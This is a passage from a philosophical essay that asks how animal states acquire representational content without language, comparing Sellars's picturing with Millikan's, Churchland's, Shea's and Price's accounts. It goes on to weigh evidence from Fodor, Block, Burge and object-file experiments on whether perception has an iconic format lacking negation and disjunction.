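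Akagi replies by separating two kinds of rule. "If you have made a promise, keep it" tells someone what to do, and only a creature that understands the rule can act on it. "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour" concerns how things ought to be, and a clock can conform to it without understanding anything. Sellars thought that many rules of language must be of this second kind, because children could never start using words if they had to understand rules first. The pattern-governed behaviour of a child, a bee or a rat can conform to such rules. The rat's state can therefore have a role with standards of correctness, and we can compare that role with that of an English sentence without implying that the rat can justify anything. Akagi argues that if this is a mistake, it was already in Sellars's 1954 account of language and was not new in 1981.

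The reply answers the charge that Sellars treated rats as able to give reasons, but it doesn't explain awareness. A clock can strike at the correct time without being aware of the hour. For an animal to be aware, its states must also form a map that it uses to get around, and the standard of correctness must apply to that map.

O'Shea answers a different part of the charge by suggesting that in animals biological function takes the place of the logical space of reasons. A state represents food because of its place in a system that evolved to find food, and neither the sensation nor any other single item represents anything by itself. The reply depends on distinguishing "innate" from "given". "Innate" describes where an ability came from, whereas the given is supposed to be independent of every other ability. A bee is born with many abilities that depend on one another, so these innate abilities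 are not given in this sense.

O'Shea's reply does not treat the bee's state as a justification. According to Sellars, human beings also have a primitive map-making system, and a state of that system may cause a herder to believe there is a lion in the grass before she has put anything into words. Sellars would fall back into the Myth if this state justified her belief just by occurring. He can avoid that by treating the state as part of the cause of her belief, and by requiring her to know something about how reliable such beliefs are in poor light. The buffalo has no reasons to give, so any standard of correctness for its states has to come from biological function. A clock's standard comes from the people who make and use it, so the comparison with clocks cannot show that natural selection can supply one.

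## How a picturing state acquires content

It is easier to judge whether natural selection can supply a standard of correctness if we consider an animal simpler than a buffalo, such as an imaginary frog-like creature that lives at the edge of a pond. When a small shadow moves across its retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, cells in its brain fire. Which cells fire depends on the direction of whatever casts the shadow, and the creature flicks its tongue in that direction. It usually catches a fly. It also remembers where it last swallowed something and returns there when it is hungry.

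In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues reported that some fibres in a frog's optic nerve respond best to small, dark, moving objects. Bergman lists three plausible contents for the state that makes a frog snap: that a fly is present, that food is present, or merely that a small dark object is moving. The shadow on the retina is another candidate. A stray pellet from an air gun could produce the same state, although it would be strange to say that the state represents pellets. The choice of content determines which snaps are mistakes.

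| What makes the cells fire | If the state represents a fly | If it represents a small dark object in front of the eye | If it represents a shadow on the retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A pellet | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A speck drifting inside the eye | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| A random discharge | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

Suppose that out of 100 firings, flies cause 80, pellets and drifting seeds cause 15, specks in the eye cause 4, and 1 is random. The state then occurs with a fly 80 times, with a small dark object 95 times and with a shadow 99 times. If a state represented whatever it occurred with most reliably, this one would represent shadows, and a creature that ate pellets in response to it would not be making a mistake.

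The simplest causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, does no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If the fox is one of the causes that fix the content of her belief, she believes that there is a cat or a small fox, and she is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The theory gives the pond creature's state the content "a fly or a pellet or a seed", but the "or" comes from our list of causes, and nothing in the creature works like it.

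### Uniformities and the rules behind them

Sellars had a good account of how picturing states acquire content in people. *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition* (O'Shea, 2018) describes how a rule can sustain a regular response. For Sellars, English speakers ought to respond to red apples with •this red apple• thoughts, and adults who accept this rule train children until they do. This training produces a regular causal link between apples and words, which is the kind of uniformity that makes up picturing.

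Suppose a child calls a pellet a fly. Her parents can pick up the pellet, show her that it is metal, and correct her. Such corrections connect the word "fly" with flies, even though pellets and shadows have also prompted her to say it. The pond creature has no one to correct it, and the uniformities in its responses cover pellets as well as flies.

Sellars also required an animal's states to lead to one another and to action. In an example from Koons and Sachs, a hungry animal recognizes a landmark, goes to a certain bush, looks for berries and eats them. Because of these transitions, its states represent the bush as reachable from the landmark and the berries as edible.

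The pond creature's memory helps in the same way. It leads the creature back to a place in the pond where there may be more flies. The retinal shadow isn't at that place, so it is a poor candidate for what the creature's state represents. But the creature also returns to places where it swallowed pellets. The way its states work together therefore narrows what they could represent without explaining why responding to a pellet is a mistake.

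### Selected functions

Ruth Garrett Millikan, who studied with Sellars, looked for the missing standard in the history of the species. Her theory is a version of teleosemantics, the view that the content of a mental state depends on biological functions. Roughly, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A damaged heart still has this function, so we can say that it isn't working properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of these theories regard such standards as descriptive, meaning that they don't imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

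Millikan distinguishes the mechanism that produces a state from the mechanism that uses it. In the pond creature, the eye and brain produce the state, and the tongue and gut use it. Snapping helped the creature's ancestors only when it brought in food. To explain how it did so, we need to mention a mapping between which cells fired and where the food was. When the cells for 20 degrees to the left fired and the animal ate, there was food 20 degrees to the left. For Millikan, a state's content is the condition that this mapping pairs with it. A mapping that pairs the same cells with food 30 degrees to the left doesn't explain how the ancestors got their food.

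This makes the pellet a mistake even if the creature's eyes and tongue work perfectly. The creature could be wrong most of the time. Suppose seeds blow across the pond all autumn, and only 10 snaps in 100 catch a fly. The state still represents food, because occasional meals like these explain why the creature has the mechanism. A theory based on correlation would imply that the state doesn't represent food.

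The history can still be described in more than one way, because the flies that the ancestors ate were both food and small dark moving objects. Fred Dretske's theory suggests the second description. He held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it indicates a condition only if, in normal circumstances, the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs. If seeds were always blowing about, the ancestors' states never made it certain that there was a fly, only that something small and dark was moving. The state would then be correct when a pellet caused it. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a similar disagreement about neurons that might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot, and adds that we are reluctant to accept that their content is indeterminate.

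Millikan's account handles the pellet better, because "something small and dark" leaves out why snapping was worth the effort. It favours "food" over "fly" for the same reason, so the creature is also mistaken about a poisoned fly. The choice between "food" and "fly" matters less. An animal with one state for flies and another for food could take something to be a fly but not food, whereas the pond creature has a single state and cannot separate the two. An accurate description of such an animal may leave the content of its state partly indeterminate.

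As Sachs explains, Millikan thinks she departs from Sellars in three ways. She holds that nature has norms that do not depend on society or reason, that picturing itself explains intentionality (the directedness of mental states at things), and that inference does not determine content. Sellars would say that a creature's state can picture a fly without signifying anything. Millikan thinks that a picture with the right history has everything intentionality requires.

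### Positions in a similarity space

Paul Churchland, another of Sellars's students, looked for content in the relations among an animal's states. He opposed the idea that thinking is basically a sequence of sentences, partly because he thought that infants' development is rational before they have any language and is continuous with the intellectual development of adults. He proposed inner maps instead, and he identified content with a second-order resemblance between a whole network of states and a range of features in the world.

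Suppose the pond creature has two groups of cells, one that fires faster for larger things and one that fires faster for quicker things. Each object it sees produces two firing rates, which we can plot as a point on a graph. Flies are small and quick, snails small and slow, herons large and quick, and turtles large and slow. On this view, a state represents flies because its point is related to the other three points in the same way that flies are related to snails, herons and turtles. If an illness raised all the firing rates by the same amount, the distances between the points would stay the same, and so would the contents.

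Four points are too few to fix the contents. If they form a rectangle, we can flip it so that the fly point matches snails and the snail point matches flies, without changing any distance. A larger, less regular arrangement avoids this, so the account works better for creatures that distinguish many things.

The pellet is a harder case for this account. A pellet is small and quick, so the creature has placed it correctly if the graph portrays size and speed, but wrongly if the graph portrays what is good to eat. The distances among the states do not determine which of these the graph portrays. Churchland judged maps by how useful they are, which would favour the food reading. But then the graph's content depends partly on the creature's needs, or on the history that Millikan appeals to.

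### Exploited correspondence

Shea's account of content in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines structure with function. He calls the question of what determines a representation's content the "content question", and notes that it has no agreed answer even though psychologists routinely rely on representations. In his account, a system has a task function if it produces some outcome in a range of circumstances and if that outcome has been stabilized by a process such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's own contribution to keeping the organism alive. The account might apply to trained networks because they learn from feedback.

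A state gets its content from the relation to the world that the system exploits to perform its task. That relation can be a correlation, as with the state that makes the pond creature snap. The state also correlates with shadows, but this helps the creature only because shadows usually go with flies. The correlation with flies, or with food, explains more directly how the creature gets fed, so the state misrepresents the pellet.

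The relation can also be a correspondence between structures. Rats have "place cells", each active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and Shea argues that rats use this pattern to work out routes. The pattern therefore represents which places are close to one another. Countless other correspondences exist between a rat's brain and its surroundings, such as one between the sizes of some cells and the heights of some trees, but they have no content because the rat doesn't use them.

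Sellars's method of projection has much the same purpose. Shea also explains why some uses count as successes, which the pellet example requires.

The accounts differ most about a creature with no past. Suppose lightning strikes the mud and by chance produces an exact duplicate of the pond creature, and the duplicate snaps at a fly and eats it. For Millikan, the duplicate's state has no content because it has no history of selection. Churchland could allow it content at once, since the duplicate's states are arranged like the original's. Shea accepts that the state has no content at first, but thinks the duplicate begins to acquire task functions once its snapping has helped to keep it alive. His answer seems the most reasonable of the three because it requires only enough of a past to distinguish a success from something the creature merely happens to do, rather than thousands of generations.

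Shea reports in his reply to reviewers that Frances Egan objected that contents explain nothing on his account. If we know that the firing correlates with flies and that snapping at flies kept the ancestors alive, saying that the firing represents a fly may seem to add nothing. In one sense this is right, because the content isn't a further cause alongside the firing. But the book argues that, without content, even a complete description of the neurons would not explain why their activity produces behaviour that suits the surroundings. Saying that the firing represents a fly connects the activity to those surroundings. It also lets us count the pellet and the seed as failures of the same kind, although they have little else in common.

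### Price's two kinds of representation

Huw Price distinguishes two notions of representation. An *e-representation* ("e" for "environment") is a state that varies systematically with something in the surroundings, as the firing in the pond creature does. An *i-representation* ("i" for "inferential") has propositional content because of its role in reasoning. "Seven is a prime number" is an i-representation, and it need not track anything in the environment. A herder's report that there is a fly on a reed is both an e-representation and an i-representation.

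According to Sachs, Price rejects the assumption that every statement has the function of representing a state of affairs in the world. Philosophers who assume this must either look for moral facts and numbers that moral and mathematical claims correspond to, or deny that those claims are genuine statements. Price avoids this choice by holding that a claim can have content through its inferential role, whether or not it tracks anything. On his view, some areas of language track the environment much more than others.

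Price recognizes that this is close to the distinction between picturing and signifying. It also fits "not" and "or", which have roles in inference but don't vary with anything in the surroundings.

But e-representation is looser than picturing. Sellars required a mapping between two structures, together with a method of projection, whereas Price requires only that one thing vary with another. The creature's state varies with flies, dark objects and shadows, so in Price's sense it e-represents all of them. His distinction explains why an account of the pond creature need not be an account of what "fly" means in English. It doesn't settle which of the three the creature's state is about, so that question is left to the other theories.

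### From a map to an action

All these accounts depend on what a creature does, but a map by itself doesn't make anything move. Sellars wrote in *Naturalism and Ontology* that maps have no words for actions. A map may show that Chicago is north of Urbana, but "I should go north" appears only when someone translates the map into language.

Koons and Sachs try to close this gap with what they call material practical inference. Sellars held that material inferences, such as the step from rain to a wet street, need no general premise. Koons and Sachs think the same is true of practical reasoning, although Sellars thought the step from a situation to an intention relied on a general principle. In their example, Isabella sees a lake, a view, a shady tree, wild orchids and a hippopotamus charging at her. She recognises that the hippopotamus matters most and jumps across a moat, without needing the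 premise that one should flee from charging hippopotamuses.

If people can make this step without a general premise, so can animals. Koons and Sachs describe a Humean version of it, in which representing a nearby predator leads directly to flight. A prairie dog's call represents an intruder as a threat partly because other prairie dogs take cover when they hear it. An animal's state might represent only a brown lion crouching in long grass when considered apart from its effects on behaviour, but as part of the whole system it represents a dangerous lion. Millikan uses the term "pushmi-pullyu" representation for a similar idea, that a single state both describes a situation and directs a response.

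The proposal explains how a map without "if" or "should" can guide action, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that each state is practical in itself. Koons and Sachs also give the example of a rabbit that updates its position on an inner map. The rabbit uses the same map to reach shelter when it is in danger and berries when it is hungry. The map seems to describe where things are, while fear or hunger determines what the rabbit does. As Koons and Sachs say, it would not be a map without some such use, but it doesn't follow that the mark for the bush always means "go there".

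Their account also explains how feedback improves a map. Suppose Isabella's map puts Chicago south of Urbana. When she drives south and does not reach Chicago, she has a practical reason to change the map. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly and finds it disgusting will avoid monarchs afterwards. But Koons and Sachs deny that the bird did anything wrong, because no other bird would hold it to account. Millikan would call the bird's state a misrepresentation. The two views are closer than they seem, because Millikan's norms are descriptive. The bird's state was incorrect in the way a heart can be defective, even though the bird broke no rule.

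We cannot define a mistake by feedback alone. If the pond creature cannot taste lead, it will never learn to avoid lead pellets and will keep making the same mistake.

### Predicting the next shadow

Sachs suggests that neuroscience may already have a theory of how brains picture, called predictive processing. On this theory, the brain has many levels, each predicting the activity of the level below it. When a prediction fails, the lower level sends up the difference between the predicted and actual activity, called the prediction error. If the error is large and the signal reliable, the higher level changes its prediction. On Sachs's reading, animals improve their picturing by learning to predict better.

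In the pond creature, a high level might predict that a fly will keep turning as it crosses the pond. If the object is a pellet instead, it will move in a smooth curve and sink, so the lower levels will send up an error and the creature may give up the chase. This would let the creature correct a state before acting, without any sign for "not".

However, a representation can be false without producing a prediction error, or true and still produce one. A metal fly on a wire could move exactly as the creature expects until the creature bites it, while a real fly in a gust of wind could make every prediction wrong. A brain could also reduce its errors by becoming very good at predicting shadows, so something other than error reduction must explain why its predictions are about flies. Selected functions and task functions are plausible candidates.

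Sachs prefers Andy Clark's "radical" version of the theory, on which the brain's models serve to produce quick, useful action rather than to describe the world neutrally. He thinks this version requires us to give up the isomorphism between map and world that Sellars wanted, because such models represent opportunities for action from the animal's own point of view.

This may concede too much. A map that shows only what matters to its user can still match the relations among the things it shows. A map for cyclists, for example, can leave out the motorways and still be accurate about hills. Sachs himself cites Paweł Gladziejewski, who argues that the models in predictive processing are structural and compares them to maps. The radical version rules out a complete and neutral picture, but Sellars already allowed pictures to be more or less adequate, and judged them by how useful they are for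 getting around.

### Whether picturing is idle or another Given

Critics of Sellars have called picturing a fifth wheel, because people can only find out whether a picture is correct by using their language. As Jay Rosenberg pointed out, to find out whether "a is red" is a correct picture, we just need to find out whether a is red. Nobody can stand outside language and compare it with the world, so picturing may seem to do nothing. Robert Brandom recalled that Sellars eventually admitted he did not clearly understand how picturing was related to the rules of language.

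Koons and Sachs accept that picturing provides no independent test, but they think it still explains something. Isabella discovers her mistake through her beliefs about where she is, and she has those beliefs because Chicago is in the other direction. The mismatch between her map and the roads explains why the map keeps failing, whether or not she thinks about the mismatch. This is a good reply for speakers. The objection doesn't arise for the pond creature, because it has no rules of language that could make picturing redundant.

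A second worry is that picturing revives the Myth of the Given. It would do so only if a picture justified a belief just by occurring, and the same is true of the map-making states that people share with animals.

John McDowell raised a related difficulty when he called sense impressions "idle wheels" and asked how they can help show that our thoughts are about the world if they have no place among reasons. deVries (2011), in *Sellars vs. McDowell on the Structure of Sensory Consciousness*, replies that a cause of knowledge need not be something we know first. We see a tree through a window without inferring from the state of the glass that it is there, but an account of how glass transmits light can still help us work out when to trust what we see. The same reply works for picturing, as long as Sellarsians use picturing to explain why perceptual reports are reliable and not as evidence for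 those reports.

McDowell also rejects Sellars's claim that meaning is not a relation to the world. O'Shea notes that McDowell accuses Sellars of a "blind spot" about the kind of semantics developed by Alfred Tarski and Donald Davidson. Such a theory of German might include the statement that "rot" is true of a thing if and only if the thing is red. This relates a word to red things without mentioning the property of redness, so a nominalist has no reason to object. Sachs concedes that if McDowell is right and intentionality is a relation, we do not need picturing.

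That concession is too quick, because picturing could still explain how states keep track of things even if meaning is also a relation. McDowell's argument does weaken Sellars's main reason for denying that meaning is a relation, namely that such a relation would lead to universals. But the statement about "rot" does not explain how German speakers came to use the word for red things, and it doesn't apply to a creature without words.

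### Minds without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and deny that the minds of animals and infants have any content. They argue that content requires a state that presents the world as being a certain way, and that only creatures with language have such states. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings cannot be true or false. In their view, the pond creature responds to flies, and may even be directed at them, without representing anything.

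Sachs replies that they assume all representation is what Price calls i-representation. If content has to be the kind that sentences have, the creature unsurprisingly lacks it. He adds that picturing could help with a problem that Hutto and Glenda Satne raised. Children must be able to tell things apart before they can learn a language, so this ability cannot depend on language. Hutto and Satne explain it with a basic directedness that has no content, while Sachs thinks infants picture the people around them.

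This shows that another kind of representation is possible, but not that the creature has it. Mann and Pain answer more directly, arguing that Hutto and Myin overlook the difference between natural covariation, as in the tree rings, and a mapping defined by functions, which can make a state true or false. They do not think a basic representation must also present its object in one way rather than another, as "the morning star" and "the evening star" do for the planet Venus.

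Hutto and Myin could respond that having a function does not always mean having content. A heart has the function of pumping blood, and it fails if there is no blood, but a heartbeat doesn't represent blood. The pond creature differs because its states form a system. When the cells for 20 degrees left fire, the snap succeeds only if there is food 20 degrees to the left, and when the cells for 30 degrees left fire, the food must be 30 degrees to the left. A change in the state changes what the world has to be like for the response to work. This is a modest kind of content, but it is enough for a snap at a pellet to count as a mistake.

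### Conflict without "not"

Brandom describes a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" when it sees red things. According to O'Shea, Brandom denies that the parrot has the concept of red, partly because it does not treat "That's red" as incompatible with "That's green". This raises a difficulty for every state without logical connectives, because a creature seems to need a new state that conflicts with the old one to correct a mistake, and "not" is the usual way to express a conflict.

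Even if two of a creature's states exclude each other, the creature may not treat any two claims as incompatible. The buffalo's cells for a waterhole cannot fire both quickly and slowly at once, and separate groups of cells can suppress each other. If there is a fly on the left and another on the right, a creature's cells for the two directions may still suppress each other, because it has only one tongue and cannot snap both ways at once.

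A case with no action to choose would provide better evidence. Suppose a well-fed creature watches one fly move from a reed to a lily pad, and its memory of the fly on the reed disappears as soon as it sees the fly land. Suppose also that when two flies settle in those places, it remembers both. The creature would then be excluding only combinations that cannot be true together. This is enough for correction and doesn't require a state that means "not".

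Koons and Sachs quote the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who thinks that animals use something like negation and exclusion as procedures rather than as parts of what they represent. They also suggest that negative sentences, which picture nothing themselves, help people picture by stopping them from forming or keeping faulty pictures. On this view, "not" serves part of the same function for a speaker that suppression serves for the pond creature.

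Deleting an item from a map does only part of what negation does, because a speaker can reject a claim without replacing it. A herder who hears "There is no fly on the reed" can remember that and later use it to work out where the fly must be. The pond creature can delete the fly from the reed on its map, but the map is then the same as it was before the creature looked there, unless the creature treats every unmarked place as empty.

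## Whether perception has the format of a picture

People, unlike the pond creature, can think that there is no fly on the reed, but it is less clear whether they can see that there is none. If seeing works like a picture, they see only the reed, and any negation comes from what they then think about it.

The disagreement is about the format of perception, which is the structure of the representation itself rather than its content. A drawing has an iconic format, in which parts of the representation stand for parts or magnitudes of what is represented. A sentence has a discursive format, which combines separate symbols according to a grammar. Both formats can have the same content. For example, a line three centimetres long on a scale drawing and the words "three metres" can both give the height of a hut. If Sellars was right about introspection, we cannot determine the format of seeing from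 how it feels, so we have to look at what perceivers can and cannot do.

### Fodor and the parts of a picture

The philosopher Jerry Fodor is best known for the hypothesis that people think in a language of thought, an inner system of symbols with its own grammar. In late work such as "The Revenge of the Given" (2007), he argued that perception begins with icons rather than with such symbols. His test for an icon was the "picture principle", that if P is a picture of X, then parts of P are pictures of parts of X. A photograph of a lion can be cut up along any lines, and each piece will show part of the lion or its surroundings. A sentence, however, can be divided into units of meaning only in certain ways. In "The lion is on the hill", "the lion" and "on the hill" are units of meaning, but "lion is on the" is not.

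Fodor concluded that icons have no logical structure. If every part of an icon works by showing part of the scene, no part can work as "not" or "all". He also thought that icons do not divide a scene into individual things. A photograph of three sleeping lions records the light from each point, and the viewer has to work out which patches of fur belong to the same lion. People seem to see separate objects, so this creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks perception is iconic. Raftopoulos (2020) takes up this difficulty in *Object individuation by iconic content*.

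The argument about logic works for pure icons. But a herder can add a loop that means "not" to a map and leave the rest iconic, so Fodor also needed evidence that perception uses icons alone.

Some of his evidence came from experiments that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed arrays of letters, such as three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. As Ned Block (2023) recounts in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, people said they had seen all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only three or four. Sperling then sounded a tone just after the letters disappeared, high for the top row, medium for the middle row and low for the bottom row. People could now name about three of the four letters in the row it indicated. They did not know in advance which row it would be, so they must have had about three-quarters of every row available, or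 nine letters out of twelve. When the tone came a second late, this advantage almost disappeared.

Fodor thought this brief memory behaved like a photograph. A list gets longer with every item, whereas a photograph of twelve letters takes no more film than a photograph of four. But a brain with enough room could also keep a long list of letters and their positions for a fraction of a second, so the memory's large capacity is only weak evidence that its format is iconic.

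In a more helpful experiment, Sperling mixed letters with digits and used the tone to ask for only the letters or the digits. The advantage was negligible. People could select by place but not by category, as we would expect if the memory held shapes that the brain had not yet sorted into letters and digits. But Philip Merikle (1980) later found that people could select by category too. In a 2018 experiment by Michael Pratte, which Block describes, items vanished from this memory one at a time while the rest stayed as precise as before. A fading photograph would normally become less clear everywhere. The loss of whole items suggests that the brain had already divided the scene into individual things, contrary to Fodor's account of icons.

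None of this tests for connectives. Sperling's task required people to remember which letter was where, which they could do whether or not the same memory could also represent "F or P".

### Block's case against connectives in perception

Block also thinks perception is iconic, but he does not rely on the picture principle. One reason is Christopher Peacocke's example of neurons whose firing rate represents how long something lasts. A long interval contains shorter ones, but a rate of 50 firings a second does not contain a rate of 17. For Block, a representation is iconic if it mirrors what it represents by degrees. As an object turns, for instance, the perceiver's representation of it changes by an amount that depends on how far the object has turned. This mirroring resembles the matching structure that Sellars required for picturing. Block's account also allows an icon to have privileged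 parts, which Fodor's does not.

Block's argument about connectives begins with what people can see. A ball can look red, and nothing red all over is blue, but a ball cannot look not-blue without looking some other color. It also cannot look "red or blue". A purple ball looks like something between the two, and the claim that it is red or blue is false.

A better test for "or" is to give the visual system evidence for two alternatives at once. In experiments on binocular rivalry, each eye receives a different image. If one eye receives a house and the other a face, most people see the house for a short time, then the face, then the house again. Block describes an experiment by Klink and colleagues (2017) that used a masculine face and a feminine face. People who attended to details such as the eyes saw the faces alternate, while people who attended to the person's gender saw a single androgynous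 face. Neither group had an experience that, like the sentence "This is a man or a woman", left both possibilities open.

Block uses experiments on visual search as evidence against negation in perception. Some features "pop out", meaning people find them almost immediately however many other items there are. A circle with a line through its edge pops out among plain circles, but people have to search for a plain circle among circles with lines. Likewise, an orange object is easy to find among red ones, but a red object is hard to find among orange ones. The usual explanation is that orange contains some yellow, and people notice the yellow more easily than its absence. If vision could represent "no line" as easily as "line", we might expect both searches to be easy. Block acknowledges that vision can represent features that do not pop out, so these results make negation in perception less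 likely but do not rule it out.

He denies that perception contains even "and". The brain combines colour, shape and movement when someone sees a red square moving to the right, but this combination is more limited than conjunction. A speaker can join any two claims with "and", including "This is round" and "This is square", but nothing can look round and square at once. A speaker who accepts "This is red and triangular" can also assert only "This is triangular", whereas a viewer cannot remove the redness from what she sees and keep just the triangle. As on a map, the arrangement partly serves the function of "and" without containing a sign for it.

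One could reply that perception consists of simple statements, such as "That is red", which have no connectives because they are simple. Block answers that a state is propositional only if it is suitable for use in reasoning, and that perceptual states are not suitable. (This sense of "propositional" is narrower than the one in which a map is propositional because it can be right or wrong.) He points out that babies see colours for several months before they show any sign of reasoning with them, although they already reason with shapes and sizes. This dispute makes little difference to the question of connectives, because a visual system that produced only simple statements would lack "not" and "or" just as a picture does.

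Block thinks perception lacks connectives because its format is iconic. Perceptual representations vary by degrees with what they represent, and there is nothing in a scene for "not" to vary with. Someone could use a picture as a sign for "not", but they would be using it as a word. This explains well why a connective could not itself be iconic, but not why the visual system has no discursive sign to combine with its icons, as a map with loops does. Block has to rely for that on the evidence from rivalry and search.

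Other philosophers object to Block's use of format to separate perception from thought. Jacob Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, argues that some thinking has the same format as some perception, and Christopher Hill makes a similar point in *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking* (2024). If they are right, some thoughts may lack connectives too. That would weaken Block's account of the border, but it would not show that perception has connectives such as "or".

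### Burge's noun phrases

Tyler Burge agrees that perception is not propositional but describes its structure differently. According to his *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), a perceptual state has a singular element, which picks out a particular thing, and an "attributive", which represents that thing as having a property or belonging to a kind. In *Seeing-As in the Light of Vision Science*, Block abbreviates this structure as "That F". When someone looks at a tomato, the content of her perception is roughly "that red round body".

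In *Perception* (2022), Burge explains how this structure fits into an iconic format. He does not mean that the visual system contains words. A view of a whole table would be an array of such elements, each with its place, rather than a list of phrases. Sellars gave human perceptual takings a similar form, "this such", although he regarded them as conceptual.

A noun phrase such as "that red round body" can be accurate or inaccurate, since it fits the tomato but not a cucumber. But someone who says only this phrase has not asserted anything, and another person could not use it as a premise. Perception likewise contains no claims, so it cannot contain connectives that join whole claims.

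English also allows connectives inside noun phrases, as in "that red or green body" and "that body that is not red", so the comparison with noun phrases does not by itself rule them out. Burge's account does more to rule them out by distinguishing perceptual attributives from concepts. People can use concepts in "pure attributions" such as "Cats are mammals" without picking out any particular cat, whereas a perceptual attributive occurs only when the perceiver applies it to something she perceives.

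A speaker who says "that red or green body" or "that body that is not red" uses "red" without applying it to the body. The first phrase leaves open whether the body is red, and the second denies that it is. Burge's perceptual states have no elements that are present but not applied. This explains why they lack connectives such as "or" and "not" better than Fodor's picture principle does, because it allows perception to have a good deal of structure. A state can pick something out and characterize it, as a name in Jumblese does, even if it cannot represent a characterization while leaving open whether it applies.

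### Object files

*The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) makes the strongest recent case for a discursive format in perception. It argues that a language of thought tends to have six properties: separable constituents, constituents that keep their identity when they change roles, predicates combined with arguments (as in "John smokes"), logical operators, the ability to represent abstract categories without sensory detail, and support for automatic inference. A system need not have all six, but having some is supposed to make the others more likely.

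Their main example from perception is the object file, a temporary record that the visual system keeps of an object as it moves and changes. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs introduced a standard test for object files in 1992. Letters appear in two boxes and vanish, the boxes move, and a letter appears in one of them. People name this letter faster if it was in the same box before than if it was in the other, usually by tens of milliseconds. They saw the letter beforehand in both cases, so the difference must depend on which box it was in.

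This benefit can persist when the format changes. In an experiment by Robert Gordon and David Irwin (2000), the boxes contained words, such as "apple" and "bread". The words vanished, the boxes moved for a second and a half, and a picture appeared in one of them. People named a picture of an apple faster when it appeared in the box that had held the word "apple".

Kerry Jordan and colleagues (2010) showed people two pictures, such as a telephone and a hammer, each in its own box. After a second and a half the pictures disappeared, and the empty boxes moved for one second. A sound then came from the direction of one box, and people had to say whether it matched either picture.

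| Sound from the telephone's box | Correct answer | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ringing | Yes | Fastest |
| Banging | Yes | Slower |
| A whistle | No | Slowest |

The important comparison is between ringing and banging, because the correct answer is the same for both and only the ringing matches the box it comes from. A ring shares no shape or colour with a picture of a telephone, so the object file seems to contain something more abstract, such as the category "telephone". It also seems to contain more than a loose association, because Gordon and Irwin found in an earlier study that the benefit did not carry over from "bread" to "butter".

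Quilty-Dunn and colleagues also describe evidence that people lose the features of an object separately. Someone may remember whether a book was open but forget its colour, or remember a feature correctly but assign it to the wrong object. This is easy to explain if the object file consists of separate predicates attached to something like a name. In a photograph of a red square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape, so you can't remove the colour and leave the shape.

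Block replies that these experiments are about memory. While the boxes are moving, people see that they are empty. In another experiment, the benefit lasted for eight seconds, far longer than the memory Sperling studied, which fades within a few hundred milliseconds. Block concludes that the object files in these experiments belong to working memory, which holds information for use in a task, and that the abstract content may enter only at that stage.

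An experiment by Yuna Kwak and Clayton Curtis (2022) makes this plausible. They scanned the brains of people who were remembering either the tilt of a striped pattern or the direction of a cloud of moving dots. A computer program trained on brain activity from one task could work out the remembered angle in the other. When the researchers turned the activity into an image, both memories appeared as a stripe at the relevant angle. Working memory had discarded most of what people saw and kept what they needed for the task.

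Block's evidence about seeing objects comes from apparent motion. In *Let's Get Rid of the Concept of an Object File* (2023), he describes displays by Ken Nakayama and colleagues that alternate between bars at two angles. People see the bars rotate through the angles in between, which the screen never shows. If the experimenters change the depth cues so that the bars no longer stand out as objects, people stop seeing the rotation. Block argues that we would expect these smooth intermediate stages if the representation of the object is iconic.

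E. J. Green objects that any theory would have to predict the apparent motion. Block answers that alternating images do not always produce it, and that a discursive theory gives us no reason to expect a rotation. But the visual system could produce a rotation by repeatedly updating a number for the angle, much as a computer animates a bar. The experiment shows that the content changes by degrees, but it is weaker evidence that the vehicle does.

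Block's point about memory is still a good one. The change from a picture to a sound shows that people keep an abstract record of an object they have seen, but it doesn't show that this record was part of seeing it.

### From predicates to connectives

Even if object files belong to perception, the evidence for them concerns predication. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say they know of no research on whether object files contain logical operators. The experiments show that a file can represent an object as a telephone, but do not test whether it can represent the object as *not* a telephone, or as either a telephone or a hammer.

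The clustering argument, on which the discovery of predicates is supposed to make connectives more likely, may fill this gap for the mind as a whole, but it is a poor guide to a single system that keeps track of objects. Such a system needs to attach features to the right things and update them, and it can do both without "not" or "or". Jumblese can have connectives without predicates, and an object file might have only the predicates.

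The paper's evidence for connectives comes from research on learning. In a study by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2016), adults learned invented words from examples. One such word, "wudsy", might mean the tallest object that is blue or green. The researchers compared the adults' answers with those of computer models that had different basic operations. Models that relied on features alone or on similarity to earlier examples matched poorly. Models with one basic connective, from which they could build the others, did better, and models that started with "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better still. Adding quantifiers improved the match further.

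The models with one connective can express the same combinations as those with several, but they differ in which combinations are simple, and therefore easy to learn. The result suggests that "or" is a basic operation for these adults. But they all spoke a language and had time to think about the examples, so the study does not show that an "or" was part of what they saw.

### Seeing that a laptop has gone

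Absences are the hardest case for the view that perception has no negation. In *Seeing absence* (2013), Anya Farennikova describes a café customer who returns to her table and notices at once, without any feeling of having worked it out, that her laptop is gone. If what the customer sees includes *that there is no laptop on the table*, her perception has negative content.

Magic tricks give some support to this. Svalebjørg and colleagues (2020) found that when a trick created an illusion of absence, the impression that nothing was there persisted after people learned how the trick worked. Ordinary visual illusions persist in the same way, whereas people usually give up a judgment when they learn that it is false. But the impression could come from a positive representation that is false, with no "not" in it. When an irregular shape covers the objects on a table, for example, the visual system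 may represent a bare tabletop continuing behind it.

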